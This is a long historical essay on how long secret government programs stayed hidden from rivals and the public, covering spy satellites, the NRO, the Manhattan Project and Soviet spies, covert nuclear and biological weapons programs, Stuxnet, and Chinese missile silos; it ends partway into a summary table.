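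Officials wanted to win support for a new Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT) with the Soviet Union. Skeptics asked how the government would catch the Soviets if they cheated. Satellites would photograph Soviet missile silos and submarines, but officials were not allowed to say so. In 1974 the CIA's director, William Colby, complained that an official facing such questions had to either break the rules or seem unresponsive.

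The Nixon administration had faced the same problem with the first SALT agreement in 1972. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended admitting to satellite reconnaissance because it "is widely known," but the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, decided against doing so. Officials raised the idea again in 1974, 1976 and 1977, and each time the government chose to stay silent.

Moscow learned nothing new from Carter's admission. Details about the satellites still needed protecting, as the KH-11 had just shown, because a country that knows which satellites carry cameras also knows when to hide its weapons. The CIA's *Public Acknowledgement of the 'Fact of' Photoreconnaissance Satellites* (1978) distinguished the "fact of" satellite photography, which was about to become public, from a wide range of "facts about" it, which would stay classified. It noted that this would be awkward, since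 officials could hardly discuss the fact of satellite photography without revealing some facts about it.

The State Department later reviewed reactions to the speech and found that the harm some officials had feared did not occur. This suggests that the government could have made the admission several years earlier. Kennedy may still have been right to keep quiet in 1961, when the Soviets had no photographic satellites and were still protesting about American ones.

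### The agency that officially did not exist

The NRO's *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) told staff three days before Carter's speech that the office itself was "still not officially admissible." The Kennedy administration had founded the office on 6 September 1961 to coordinate the satellites and spy planes of the CIA and the Air Force. Its existence was classified as secret.

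The New York Times mentioned the NRO on 22 January 1971, so briefly that no other journalist followed it up. A congressional report then named the office by mistake, and the Washington Post published a long article about it on 9 December 1973. For several years afterward, the Pentagon's press office confirmed that the NRO existed if a reporter asked, but said nothing more.

In 1980 an outside consultant, Abraham Wagner, proposed declassifying the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) and pointed out in his paper that the press office was already confirming the NRO's existence. According to Richelson, the NRO's deputy director apparently circled that sentence. The press office then stopped confirming that the NRO existed, possibly because of Wagner's paper.

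This secrecy seems to have protected little by then. Richard Helms, an earlier CIA director, had feared a "slippery slope" from harmless disclosures to damaging ones. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, concluded that the NRO's existence did not deserve classification. As late as 1991, he had to call it the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency" in a magazine article, and he called the reasons "difficult to comprehend."

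The Pentagon acknowledged the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) on 18 September 1992 in a one-page *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992). By then many more people in government were using its satellites, and a review panel, the Senate's intelligence committee and the NRO's own director all favored acknowledging it. The office kept some of its secrecy, advising employees which entrances to use if they wanted to avoid the press and telling them to continue naming only their parent organizations, such as the Air Force or Navy, as their employers.

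### Jumpseat and the signals satellites

Jumpseat, a signals intelligence satellite, stayed officially secret longer than anything else in the table. The NRO's director declassified it in a memorandum dated 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *NRO Officially Declassifies JUMPSEAT First Gen Signals Intelligence Satellites* (2026), and the agency announced the decision the next month in *Declassifying JUMPSEAT* (2026). The first Jumpseat launched on 21 March 1971. Its elongated orbit took it low and fast over the southern hemisphere, then high and slowly over the north, so it could listen to the Soviet Union for long periods. One of its main jobs was to detect the radars of Soviet missile defenses. The NRO shut the program down in 2006 but kept it officially secret for another 19 years.

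Yet The Space Review's *High Jump* recounts that Aviation Week had published the satellite's Air Force code number, rocket, orbit and manufacturer a year before the first launch, and had reported that it would "monitor foreign radar activity." If that report counts as evidence, the public had evidence of Jumpseat the whole time it was flying. But few readers could have checked the report, and independent observers were still guessing at the satellite's mission in the 1980s. Soviet analysts could read Aviation Week too, but it is unknown whether they believed the report. They were wrong about the KH-11, so they may have drawn the wrong conclusion about Jumpseat as well.

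The official account of Jumpseat is still incomplete. The NRO's photographs show an infrared sensor suitable for detecting short-burning missiles, but the agency's fact sheet does not mention it. In 2023, the NRO declassified Parcae, a satellite program that monitored ships at sea, but two and a half years later it had released no documents about the program or photographs of the hardware. Canyon, a satellite from Jumpseat's era that intercepted messages between Soviet microwave towers, was still classified in early 2026.

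## How long did nuclear and biological weapons programs stay hidden?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed hidden from the public for three years, although about half a million people worked on it. It was never hidden from the Soviet Union, whose spies heard of plans for a bomb almost a year before the project formally began.

For nuclear and biological weapons, this section counts the years of secrecy from when a government founded the program or began building its main plant. The hard part of keeping the Manhattan Project secret was hiding the factories that made the bomb's fuel, which took years to build. A rival also wants to find a nuclear program before there is a bomb, while it can still stop the work or catch up. Counting from the first working bomb would give the Manhattan Project only three weeks of secrecy, from the test in the New Mexico desert on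 16 July 1945 to President Truman's announcement on 6 August.

### Half a million people and 1,500 leaks

The U.S. Army dates the start of the Manhattan Project to August 1942. Its workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project* by Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy. That figure excludes workers who had already left. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month.

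Wellerstein estimates from hiring records that the Manhattan Project hired about 485,000 people by August 1945, or one American in 250. If he is right, some 360,000 of them had left before Hiroshima and could have told their neighbors what they had seen. The true number of workers is probably a little lower, since anyone who took two jobs on the project is counted twice.

Most Manhattan Project workers did not know what the project was for, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, so they had little to reveal. A bricklayer at Hanford, for example, could describe an enormous building but not its purpose. Only a couple of thousand people worked at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb.

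FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports that the Manhattan Project's official history counts more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached someone who should not have had it, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943 investigators learned that Protestant clergymen in the South were giving sermons that contrasted the terrible energy in tiny amounts of uranium 235 with the greater power of God. The investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless. The government did not publish this part of the history until 2014.

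Newspapers mostly cooperated. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy, "atom smashing" or anything similar. Compliance was voluntary, and every editor who read the request could tell from it that the subject mattered. At Hanford, Colonel Franklin Matthias promised the local papers the story as soon as it broke if they kept quiet until then, and he kept his word on the day Hiroshima was bombed.

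The worst press leak came from John Raper, a columnist on vacation. On 13 March 1944 the Cleveland Press published his article about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico (reprinted in Wellerstein 2013, *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*). Raper named Los Alamos and its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. He also repeated rumors of huge explosions and of Oppenheimer's work on a beam to stop the engines of German planes. A spy who knew some physics could have learned a good deal from the article, because Oppenheimer was a well-known theoretical physicist.

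General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had the censors stop a follow-up in *Time*. He also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Germany and Japan do not seem to have acted on the article. Wellerstein attributes this partly to luck, since an enemy could have pieced together many other clues. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* notes that, by his account, the Army's work on an atomic weapon was already something of an "open secret" in Washington before the bomb fell.

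The secret did hold against Germany and Japan, the main countries it was meant to be kept from. Both had their own atomic research programs and heard rumors of an Allied bomb, but none of their spies got inside the project, according to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI.

### What Moscow knew

In September 1941, Soviet intelligence first learned that Britain and the United States were discussing an atomic bomb. The tip probably came from John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official who saw some of the discussions, though Cairncross later denied it. It reached Moscow within days of Britain's secret decision to begin research, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. The Soviet government knew about the discussions almost four years before the American public did.

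The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov worked out the same thing without any spies. In April 1942 he wrote to warn Stalin that British and American scientists had suddenly almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that releases the energy in a bomb. They had stopped to keep the work secret, but the gap was a clue to a reader who knew the field.

American security officers caught some of the spies who followed. In 1943 they discovered that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at Berkeley, and had some of the physicists drafted into the military to get them away from sensitive work. In 1944 they dismissed several employees at the Chicago laboratory. Successes like these may explain why the project's official history states that prompt action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information." The page containing this statement was missing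 from the published version, and FAS got it released after noticing the omission.

The official history was badly wrong, because at least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos and others worked at related sites in the United States and Canada. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet intelligence received about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of the plutonium bomb from two spies who did not know about each other. Soviet scientists could therefore compare the two versions and rule out an FBI trick. Their first bomb was almost identical to the one tested in New Mexico, and OSTI estimates that spying let them build it at least 12 to 18 months sooner.

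Some of the spies' identities stayed secret much longer than the bomb did. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, confessed in January 1950, and his confession led the FBI to David Greenglass, an Army machinist, that June. The FBI learned about Theodore Hall, a young physicist, in the early 1950s. Hall admitted nothing, and the government would not reveal in court that it had been reading old Soviet cables, so the public did not hear of him until 1995.

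The fourth spy was Oscar Seborer, an Army technician who arrived at Los Alamos in 1944. An FBI informant learned about him in 1955 from a note in which a lawyer wrote that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb." The lawyer then burned the note. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) made Seborer's role public 75 years after he arrived. The evidence had been available since 2011, on a few dozen of the tens of thousands of pages in FBI files released that year. Russian intelligence also misled historians. In the early 1990s, former KGB officers published memoirs about a Los Alamos spy called Perseus, who Klehr and Haynes say never existed. They think the story was meant to protect Hall, who was still alive.

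### The Soviet bomb

Officials in Washington knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb, but they did not know how far along it was. American intelligence agencies thought the first bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. Groves predicted that it would take 20 years, and Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

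The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on special filters, and the detection network issued its 112th alert. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111 (Burr 2009). On 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, cautiously reported "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific to Truman, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*.

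American planes collected more air, and British planes searched north of Scotland. The Navy also collected rainwater in Alaska and Washington, D.C., to look for fallout. Chemists could tell from the debris that the bomb had used plutonium, and weather experts traced the air back to the explosion. Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place. Counting from each country's first test, the Soviet bomb stayed secret from the public only four days longer than the American one.

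The Americans were lucky that the test came when it did. The network had been working routinely only since the spring of 1949, so they might have missed a test a year earlier. On 20 September, more than two weeks after the plane landed, a CIA office issued another paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Hillenkoetter later told Congress that the agency had been off by "a few months," and a senator called the error a "very bad mis-estimate."

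In *The Nuclear Spies*, which Jackson introduces in *Book Review Roundtable*, Vince Houghton blames poor organization. Groves had run all the atomic spying on Germany himself, and it worked well, but nobody was in charge of the effort against the Soviet Union. Burr describes an episode that fits this explanation. The CIA's agents had learned in detail about an East German factory making purified calcium, which the Soviets needed to produce uranium metal, but the office that wrote the estimates did not consider this information. Soviet security was also exceptionally tight. During the war, neither Britain nor the United States had any agents in Moscow.

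Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test secret so that the United States would not speed up its own weapons work. They did not know that a test could be detected from so far away, so Truman's announcement probably stunned them. Spies in the British embassy soon told them how the test had been detected, but the American government kept the details from its own citizens for many years.

### Later nuclear programs

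Other countries have built nuclear weapons without a workforce like the American or Soviet one, but all of them have needed plutonium or enriched uranium. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that making either material requires large plants or releases detectable traces, whereas a small laboratory is enough to assemble the weapon. Foreign governments have therefore usually found the plant first and had to guess about work on the weapon itself.

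The dates in the table are the ones usually given, and many of the starting dates are approximate.

| Program | Work began | Foreign intelligence identified it | Good public evidence | Owner's admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Dimona reactor | 1958 | Late 1960 (2 years) | Dec 1960 (2 years) | Dec 1960, as peaceful research |
| Israel: weapons work at Dimona | 1958 | Late 1960s (about 10 years) | Oct 1986 (28 years) | Never |
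| South Africa: bombs | 1974 | Aug 1977 (3 years) | Aug 1977, in part | Mar 1993 (19 years) |
| Iraq: electromagnetic enrichment | About 1982 | Mid-1991 (9 years) | Mid-1991 (9 years) | July 1991 |
| Syria: reactor | About 2001 | Early 2007 (6 years) | Apr 2008 (7 years) | Never under Assad |
| Iran: Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | Aug 2002 at the latest (2 years) | Aug 2002 (2 years) | By Feb 2003 |
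| Iran: Fordow enrichment plant | About 2006 | Before Sept 2009 (under 3 years) | Sept 2009 (3 years) | Sept 2009 |
| North Korea: Yongbyon centrifuge plant | About 2009 | Unknown | Nov 2010 (under 2 years) | Nov 2010 |

American U-2 spy planes photographed the Dimona site in Israel's Negev desert during construction, but the United States did not conclude until late 1960 that Israel was building a reactor there. Newspapers reported it within weeks. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research. American inspectors visited Dimona during the 1960s without finding the underground plant that extracted plutonium for bombs. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had photographed the plant while working there, gave his pictures to the *Sunday Times* of London, which published his story on 5 October 1986. By then, American intelligence had believed for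 well over a decade that Israel had nuclear weapons.

In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had spotted a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and American satellites confirmed the find. South Africa gave up the test under diplomatic pressure but secretly continued the program and built six bombs. It dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993. The 1977 discovery showed what South Africa was trying to do, but not how far it got.

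Iraq kept its program hidden longer than any other country in the table whose enrichment or reactor work foreign intelligence had not yet identified. Iraq turned to enriching uranium with giant electromagnets after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so Western analysts were not looking for it. International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong. In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers hit one of the enrichment plants without knowing what it was. A defector described the program after the war, and inspectors then photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

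Inspectors had missed Iraq's program partly because their job was to check the sites that governments declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that this older inspection system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, and that Iraq's near success led governments to strengthen it. Every weapons program that the system is known to have missed was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb. However, Iraq's program was discovered after a war fought for a different reason, its invasion of Kuwait.

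Syria built its reactor inside a plain, box-shaped building in the desert, with few visible defenses. American analysts noticed the building but could not tell what it was. In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer, and bombed the reactor that September. The American government published the evidence in April 2008. Israel kept the raid officially secret until 2018, longer than the reactor had stayed secret.

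An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002, though American officials later said they had already known about it. Western agencies had been watching the construction of the Fordow plant, inside a mountain near Qom, for some time before the American, British and French leaders revealed it on 25 September 2009. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections, about Fordow four days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret. In both cases, measuring secrecy up to the date of public exposure overstates how long the plant stayed hidden from Iran's rivals.

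North Korea revealed its own enrichment plant in November 2010, when it showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern hall. Its engineers said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Since 2002, the United States had accused the country of enriching uranium. The hall had appeared so quickly, in a building recently used for something else, that many experts suspected North Korea had practiced at a smaller site that nobody had found.

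In most cases where the time is known, foreign intelligence took between two and nine years to discover a plant, but this count excludes plants that nobody has found.

### How often intelligence agencies got it wrong

Secrecy can also make a rival think a program is further along than it is. *Weapons grade* (Koch, 2010) describes research by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo, who later published a version of it with Adam Mount. He compared American intelligence on 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, with what the countries turned out to have, and found that the United States had overestimated nine of them. An earlier version of the research, *Misunderestimation* (2006), also covered 16 countries, out of 25 possible cases, and found overestimates far more common than either underestimates or correct estimates.

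Montgomery-Amo's main explanation is politics. He argues that estimates tend to follow existing policy, and that warnings about North Korea grew more alarming as American policy toward it hardened. The most damaging example is Iraq. After missing a real program there before 1991, the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that did not exist.

Some of his cases look different now. In 2010 he counted North Korea among the overestimates and doubted American claims about its uranium enrichment, but Hecker saw the centrifuges before the end of that year. The discovery shows that it is risky to call an estimate too high while the country still has secrets, though it does not prove that the 2002 warnings were accurate.

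Other researchers have found intelligence estimates to be much more accurate. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined almost 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct, and accuracy improved greatly after the late 1950s. A researcher who compared intelligence archives from several countries wrote on the website Good Authority that well over 90 percent of the British and American estimates were correct.

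These findings conflict less than they seem to because the researchers counted different things. Montgomery-Amo gave each country one verdict, based largely on how far its program had progressed. The 2021 study counted individual judgments about intentions, and it is probably easy to judge correctly that a country without a weapons program does not want one. The agencies also judged the Soviet Union's intentions better than its progress. They were right that Stalin wanted a bomb but wrong by almost four years about when he would have it.

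### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments did not understand its size for 16 years. Of the programs that have been uncovered, it is the strongest evidence that a state can hide a very large project for a long time. Much of the account historians usually give depends on the memories of people who worked in the program.

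In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969. Soviet leaders reportedly thought the Americans were lying, and in about 1973 they secretly approved a large expansion of their existing program, partly to exploit new genetic engineering techniques. The treaty provided for no inspections that might have exposed the work.

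Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an agency that officially developed vaccines and other medical products, and did make some. Army officers in civilian clothes held many of the senior posts, and the agency's institutes worked on plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases. A factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have produced anthrax by the ton in wartime. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later said it had employed about 30,000 people. Estimates for the whole program, including the army's own laboratories, reach 60,000 or more, about half the Manhattan Project's workforce at its peak. Many junior staff had been told they were working on defenses against disease.

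An accident nearly exposed the program after six years. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and drifted over a neighborhood to the south. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

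A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported the outbreak later that year, and in March 1980 the American government publicly asked whether a germ weapon had caused it. The Soviets kept blaming meat, and in 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to present that explanation. Some Western scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the United States to give up germ weapons. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region, and people can catch it from meat. Meselson could not investigate on site until 1992. His team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the accident and found that most had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the laboratory.

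Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, gave Western governments their first inside account. In October 1989 he contacted the British during a business trip to France and defected. He told them that Biopreparat was a front for preparing plague and other diseases for use as weapons. British and American intelligence had suspected several of the army's laboratories for years, but had not realized that a large, apparently civilian network was doing the same work.

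In 1990 the American and British governments complained privately about the program to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. They did not tell the public, partly because they did not want to weaken him while he was reforming the country. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes, where their hosts denied everything but could not explain some of the equipment, such as a chamber for testing explosives. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had continued in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and in May of that year he blamed the military for the Sverdlovsk deaths. The public therefore learned the truth after about 19 years, three years later than Western intelligence.

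### Why the biological program lasted

The Soviet Union's closed society plainly helped it keep weapons programs secret. No Soviet newspaper could have printed anything like Raper's article about Los Alamos, and unhappy workers could not easily leave the country and talk. But the same society built the Soviet atomic bomb, a project that employed about 600,000 people by one estimate that Wellerstein cites, and a weather plane detected the first test within five days.

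The bigger difference is that biological weapons leave little to detect. The Soviets tested theirs on an island in the Aral Sea, and air sampling over the Pacific, which had detected their first nuclear test, could not have detected these tests. Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings, but a tank for growing anthrax looks much like one for making a vaccine or a pesticide. Even when anthrax spores killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials could blame a natural outbreak.

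This also made the civilian cover unusually strong. Israel is said to have described Dimona as a textile factory, a claim that the sight of a reactor dome would disprove. Biopreparat's cover, by contrast, was partly true, and it gave the agency a legitimate reason to buy foreign equipment and send its scientists abroad, although a scientist could use one of those trips to defect.

Western assumptions probably also helped the Soviet program stay hidden longer. American officials had decided that biological weapons had little military use, and many found it hard to believe that the Soviets would put so much effort into them after signing a treaty banning them. Analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq, where they overlooked a uranium enrichment method that the United States had abandoned.

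The program's size and organization stayed secret for 16 years, but its existence was less well hidden. The United States voiced suspicions about Sverdlovsk within seven years of the expansion and then repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. Pasechnik worked for Biopreparat, so he could not tell the British everything about the program, and Russia has never let foreign inspectors into the army's own biological laboratories.

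## What exposed secret programs against their owners' will?

An owner can reveal a secret weapon by using it, crashing it, or listing it in a public budget. Reporters, spies, and analysts with satellite pictures can also uncover it. Who learns the secret, and how much they learn, depends largely on how it gets out. Vladimir Pasechnik told the British about the Soviet germ weapons program in 1989, but the public did not learn the truth for about three more years.

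### Use and accident

Stuxnet was a computer worm that attacked the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet computer virus much older than once thought* notes that most outsiders believe the United States and Israel wrote it. By the usual account, the worm made centrifuges fail while showing their operators normal readings.

The security company Symantec found that the oldest version it had analyzed, Stuxnet 0.5, was circulating by November 2007 and may have been in development by November 2005. This version spread only through infected project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers used to program the controllers at the Natanz plant, so it was unlikely to spread elsewhere. Versions from 2009 onward spread much more aggressively, presumably because the attackers wanted to reach more of the plant's computers, but they also infected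 many computers unrelated to Natanz. Security researchers discovered the worm in mid-2010, about two years and eight months after the first known version began to spread.

Someone submitted Stuxnet 0.5 to a public malware scanning service in 2007, according to eWeek, but nobody recognized it until after later versions had become famous. By then it was no longer spreading, because its makers had programmed it to stop infecting computers after 4 July 2009.

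An attacker who uses a cyberweapon leaves a working copy on the victim's machines. Anyone who finds the copy can learn that the weapon exists and how it works, although with Stuxnet this took experts many months. A crashed aircraft also reveals technical secrets, as the U-2 did in 1960, but usually only to whoever holds the wreck. Researchers all over the world could study Stuxnet, so Iran and the public learned about it at roughly the same time, unless Iranian engineers had worked it out earlier and kept quiet. The code did not prove who had written it.

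### Budgets

Congress has to approve spending on secret U.S. weapons programs, so the budget process can expose them. On 8 February 1985, Wilson reported in *Pentagon Seeks Billions For 'Classified' Plane* that the Pentagon had listed an Air Force plane called Aurora in an unclassified document. The Pentagon planned to spend $80 million on it in fiscal 1986 and $2.27 billion in 1987. (Later retellings often give $455 million.) Wilson noted that the name was already public, but an Air Force spokesman said his orders were still to say only, "It's a classified program."

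Wilson's sources suggested that Aurora might be connected to the stealth bomber, the future B-2, though they said the big money for the bomber was in another account. Aviation enthusiasts came to prefer a more exciting theory, that Aurora was a spy plane several times faster than sound. John Andrews, who had invented the F-19, speculated that development began in 1983 and that the plane entered service around 1990. He said he got information from people who lived in the desert and loved airplanes. In 1992, the Secretary of the Air Force denied that such a plane existed.

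*The Story of the Aurora Codename* discusses the 1994 memoir of Ben Rich, who had run Lockheed's secret aircraft division. Rich supported the more mundane explanation, that Aurora was a code name for money for the competition to build the B-2. This is probably close to the truth, but Wilson's article had already named Northrop as the bomber's builder, so it is unclear why the Pentagon would have needed another $2 billion for a competition that was over. Perhaps the label had stayed attached to money for the bomber itself.

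A budget line gives rivals and the public the same information at the same time, but not much of it. Readers learned only a name and a price. The stealth bomber was already public knowledge, so the line exposed no secret program. For years, it led people to look for an airplane that apparently did not exist.

### Satellites and visible construction

Large construction sites are harder to misread, and commercial satellites can now photograph them. In March 2020, China began building silos for long-range nuclear missiles in the desert near Yumen, in the country's northwest. Decker Eveleth, an American researcher, found about 120 of them in commercial satellite pictures, and the *Washington Post* reported his discovery on 30 June 2021.

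Analysts recognized China's missile silos near Yumen by the shelters built over each one. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) explains that analysts had seen the same distinctive shelters at a Chinese missile training area, where parts of a silo were lying outside. The Yumen field covers about 700 square miles, but a typical high-resolution image covers only 30, so anyone searching such images one at a time was unlikely to find the whole field. The company Planet photographed the area almost every day in less detail, but clearly enough to show the shelters. Lewis and Eveleth at first thought that construction had begun after February 2021, but when they went back through older images, they saw work they had overlooked.

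Other analysts now knew what to look for. Matt Korda found a second field near Hami, where construction had begun in March 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*. The federation announced the find on 26 July. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, Lee used pictures from a European satellite to describe a third field, where construction had begun by mid-May. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* dates that disclosure to 12 August. The first field had stayed hidden from the public for about 15 months, the second for under five and the third for under three. American intelligence has better satellites and may well have known earlier, but no date is public.

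The pictures could not show what was inside the silos. Lewis suspected that China was building more silos than missiles, so that the United States would not know which ones to attack, while Eveleth was neutral. Both thought the silos were probably for the DF-41, a missile that can carry several warheads. The Pentagon later reported that about 100 of them held an older missile, the DF-31, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

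China may have wanted the silos to be seen. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025) mentions such speculation about the field in Xinjiang, which lies near a "re-education" camp that foreigners were already watching. However, when the Pentagon described the three fields in 2023, China's defense ministry accused it of exaggerating "the nonexistent." China acknowledged building silos only in July 2026, when state television broadcast an interview with an army engineer who called them "strategic trump cards," according to RT (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. By then, Zhang (2026) had counted some 320 silos in the three fields in *China's Nuclear Buildup*. If China had wanted credit for the silos, it might have acknowledged them sooner, though it could also have wanted Washington to see them without having to answer questions.

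### Press leaks

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, about 1,500 miles northwest of Hawaii. The Soviets searched for it and gave up, but American intelligence found it more than three miles down. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* describes how the agency tried to raise the 1,750-ton wreck with a giant claw hanging from a ship, the Glomar Explorer. The CIA couldn't hide the ship, so the billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to claim that he owned it and would use it to mine minerals from the seabed.

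The ship reached the wreck on 4 July 1974 and worked there for more than a month. Soviet crews watched for much of that time and sometimes buzzed the ship with helicopters, but they do not seem to have realized what it was lifting. The wreck broke about a third of the way to the surface, and part of it sank again. The CIA began planning a second attempt.

By then the secret was already in danger, because in June burglars had broken into the offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation and stolen documents, including one that linked him to the CIA and the ship. The CIA asked the FBI for help recovering it, and the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the police had instructions to negotiate with the burglars, using $1 million of federal money as bait. The search spread the secret to more people, and by autumn reporters had heard rumors.

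The CIA's director, William Colby, personally asked journalists not to publish, and for a while they agreed. The *Los Angeles Times* printed the first sketchy account on 7 February 1975. (The Naval Institute gives 8 January, but the CIA and the National Security Archive's *Project Azorian* both date it to February.) The columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the full story nationally on 18 March, and Seymour Hersh published more in the *New York Times* the next day. The ship's real purpose had stayed hidden for eight months after it reached the wreck.

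A rival can also learn about a secret program from the newspaper. By late June the Soviets had a ship guarding the site, and the White House canceled the second attempt. The Naval Institute thinks Moscow probably learned of the project through rumors that began with the Los Angeles police, in which case it may have known slightly before newspaper readers did.

The Ford administration would neither confirm nor deny the reports, an answer still called a "Glomar response." The CIA confirmed the operation only in February 2010, when it released an internal article that the researcher Matthew Aid had noticed cited in a footnote. Aid said in *Gone fishing*, an Associated Press story in the Lawrence Journal-World, that the article did not explain what the United States had gained from the operation.

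### Espionage and defection

Ronald Pelton was an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He filed for bankruptcy in April 1979 and resigned in July. He first tried to sell what he knew to Anderson, who published some of it but did not pay him. In 1980 Pelton went to the Soviets.

According to Unredacted's *Not Quite Another Year of the Spy* (2013), he gave them details of five operations over the next few years and received $35,000. One of the operations, Ivy Bells, tapped an undersea cable between two Soviet naval bases in the Far East. It began in the early 1970s, usually dated to 1971. The Atlantic recounts that Navy divers working from submarines attached recording pods to the cable and came back every few weeks to collect the tapes.

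In 1981, American satellites photographed Soviet warships and a salvage ship anchored over the cable. The Navy sent a submarine to recover the pod, but the divers could not find it. American officials knew they had lost the tap, but not how. The FBI had a recording of Pelton's 1980 calls to the Soviet embassy but did not identify his voice until October 1985, after a KGB officer defected and described him. Pelton confessed to two FBI agents in a hotel that November, apparently thinking they wanted him to become a double agent.

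The American public still knew very little, although the *New York Times* had reported in 1975 that submarines could plug into Soviet cables on the seabed. The *Washington Post* had a story about Ivy Bells ready by December 1985 but held it for months, and President Reagan telephoned the paper's publisher about it. NBC broadcast a general account in May 1986, during the week Pelton's trial began, and the *Post* then published its own version. Colby's arrangement over the Glomar Explorer had also collapsed once one news organization went ahead.

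Kaplan and Robinson (1986) noticed in *Pelton's 'Top-Secret' Intelligence Not So Secret* that the government was contradicting itself. Prosecutors argued in court that Pelton had destroyed a valuable program by telling the Soviets about it, while officials in Washington threatened to prosecute reporters because even speculation might give the Soviets new information. The Soviets may indeed not have known some details. But Kaplan and Robinson's sources also said that publicity could embarrass the United States, since its submarines had been entering Soviet waters.

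The trial exposed only what the NSA was willing to reveal. Its officials agreed to discuss the cable tap in general terms to avoid mentioning their work on Soviet ciphers, which Pelton had also betrayed. The KGB had known about the tap for six years before the public got a clear account, and it still knew far more than the jury did.

Moscow may have learned of the tap before Pelton disclosed it. He testified that the Soviets already knew of the program, and the *Post*'s sources blamed an earlier collision between submarines for exposing it. Pelton had an obvious reason to play down the damage he had done, but if he was right, the tap stayed secret for less than nine years.

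### All the dated cases

The table includes every program from the preceding sections that has a usable exposure date, timed from the same starting point as before. The new cases are timed from the first known spread of Stuxnet, the ship's arrival over the submarine, the first cable tap, and the start of construction on each silo field. The Soviet bomb is timed from its first test, unlike the other nuclear programs. "Rivals" includes any foreign government with a strong reason to look. Aurora is missing because the budget line exposed no secret program. The GRAB and Gambit satellites are missing because there is no firm date for when either audience found out about them.

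| Class | Case | Hidden from rivals | How rivals learned | Hidden from the public | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
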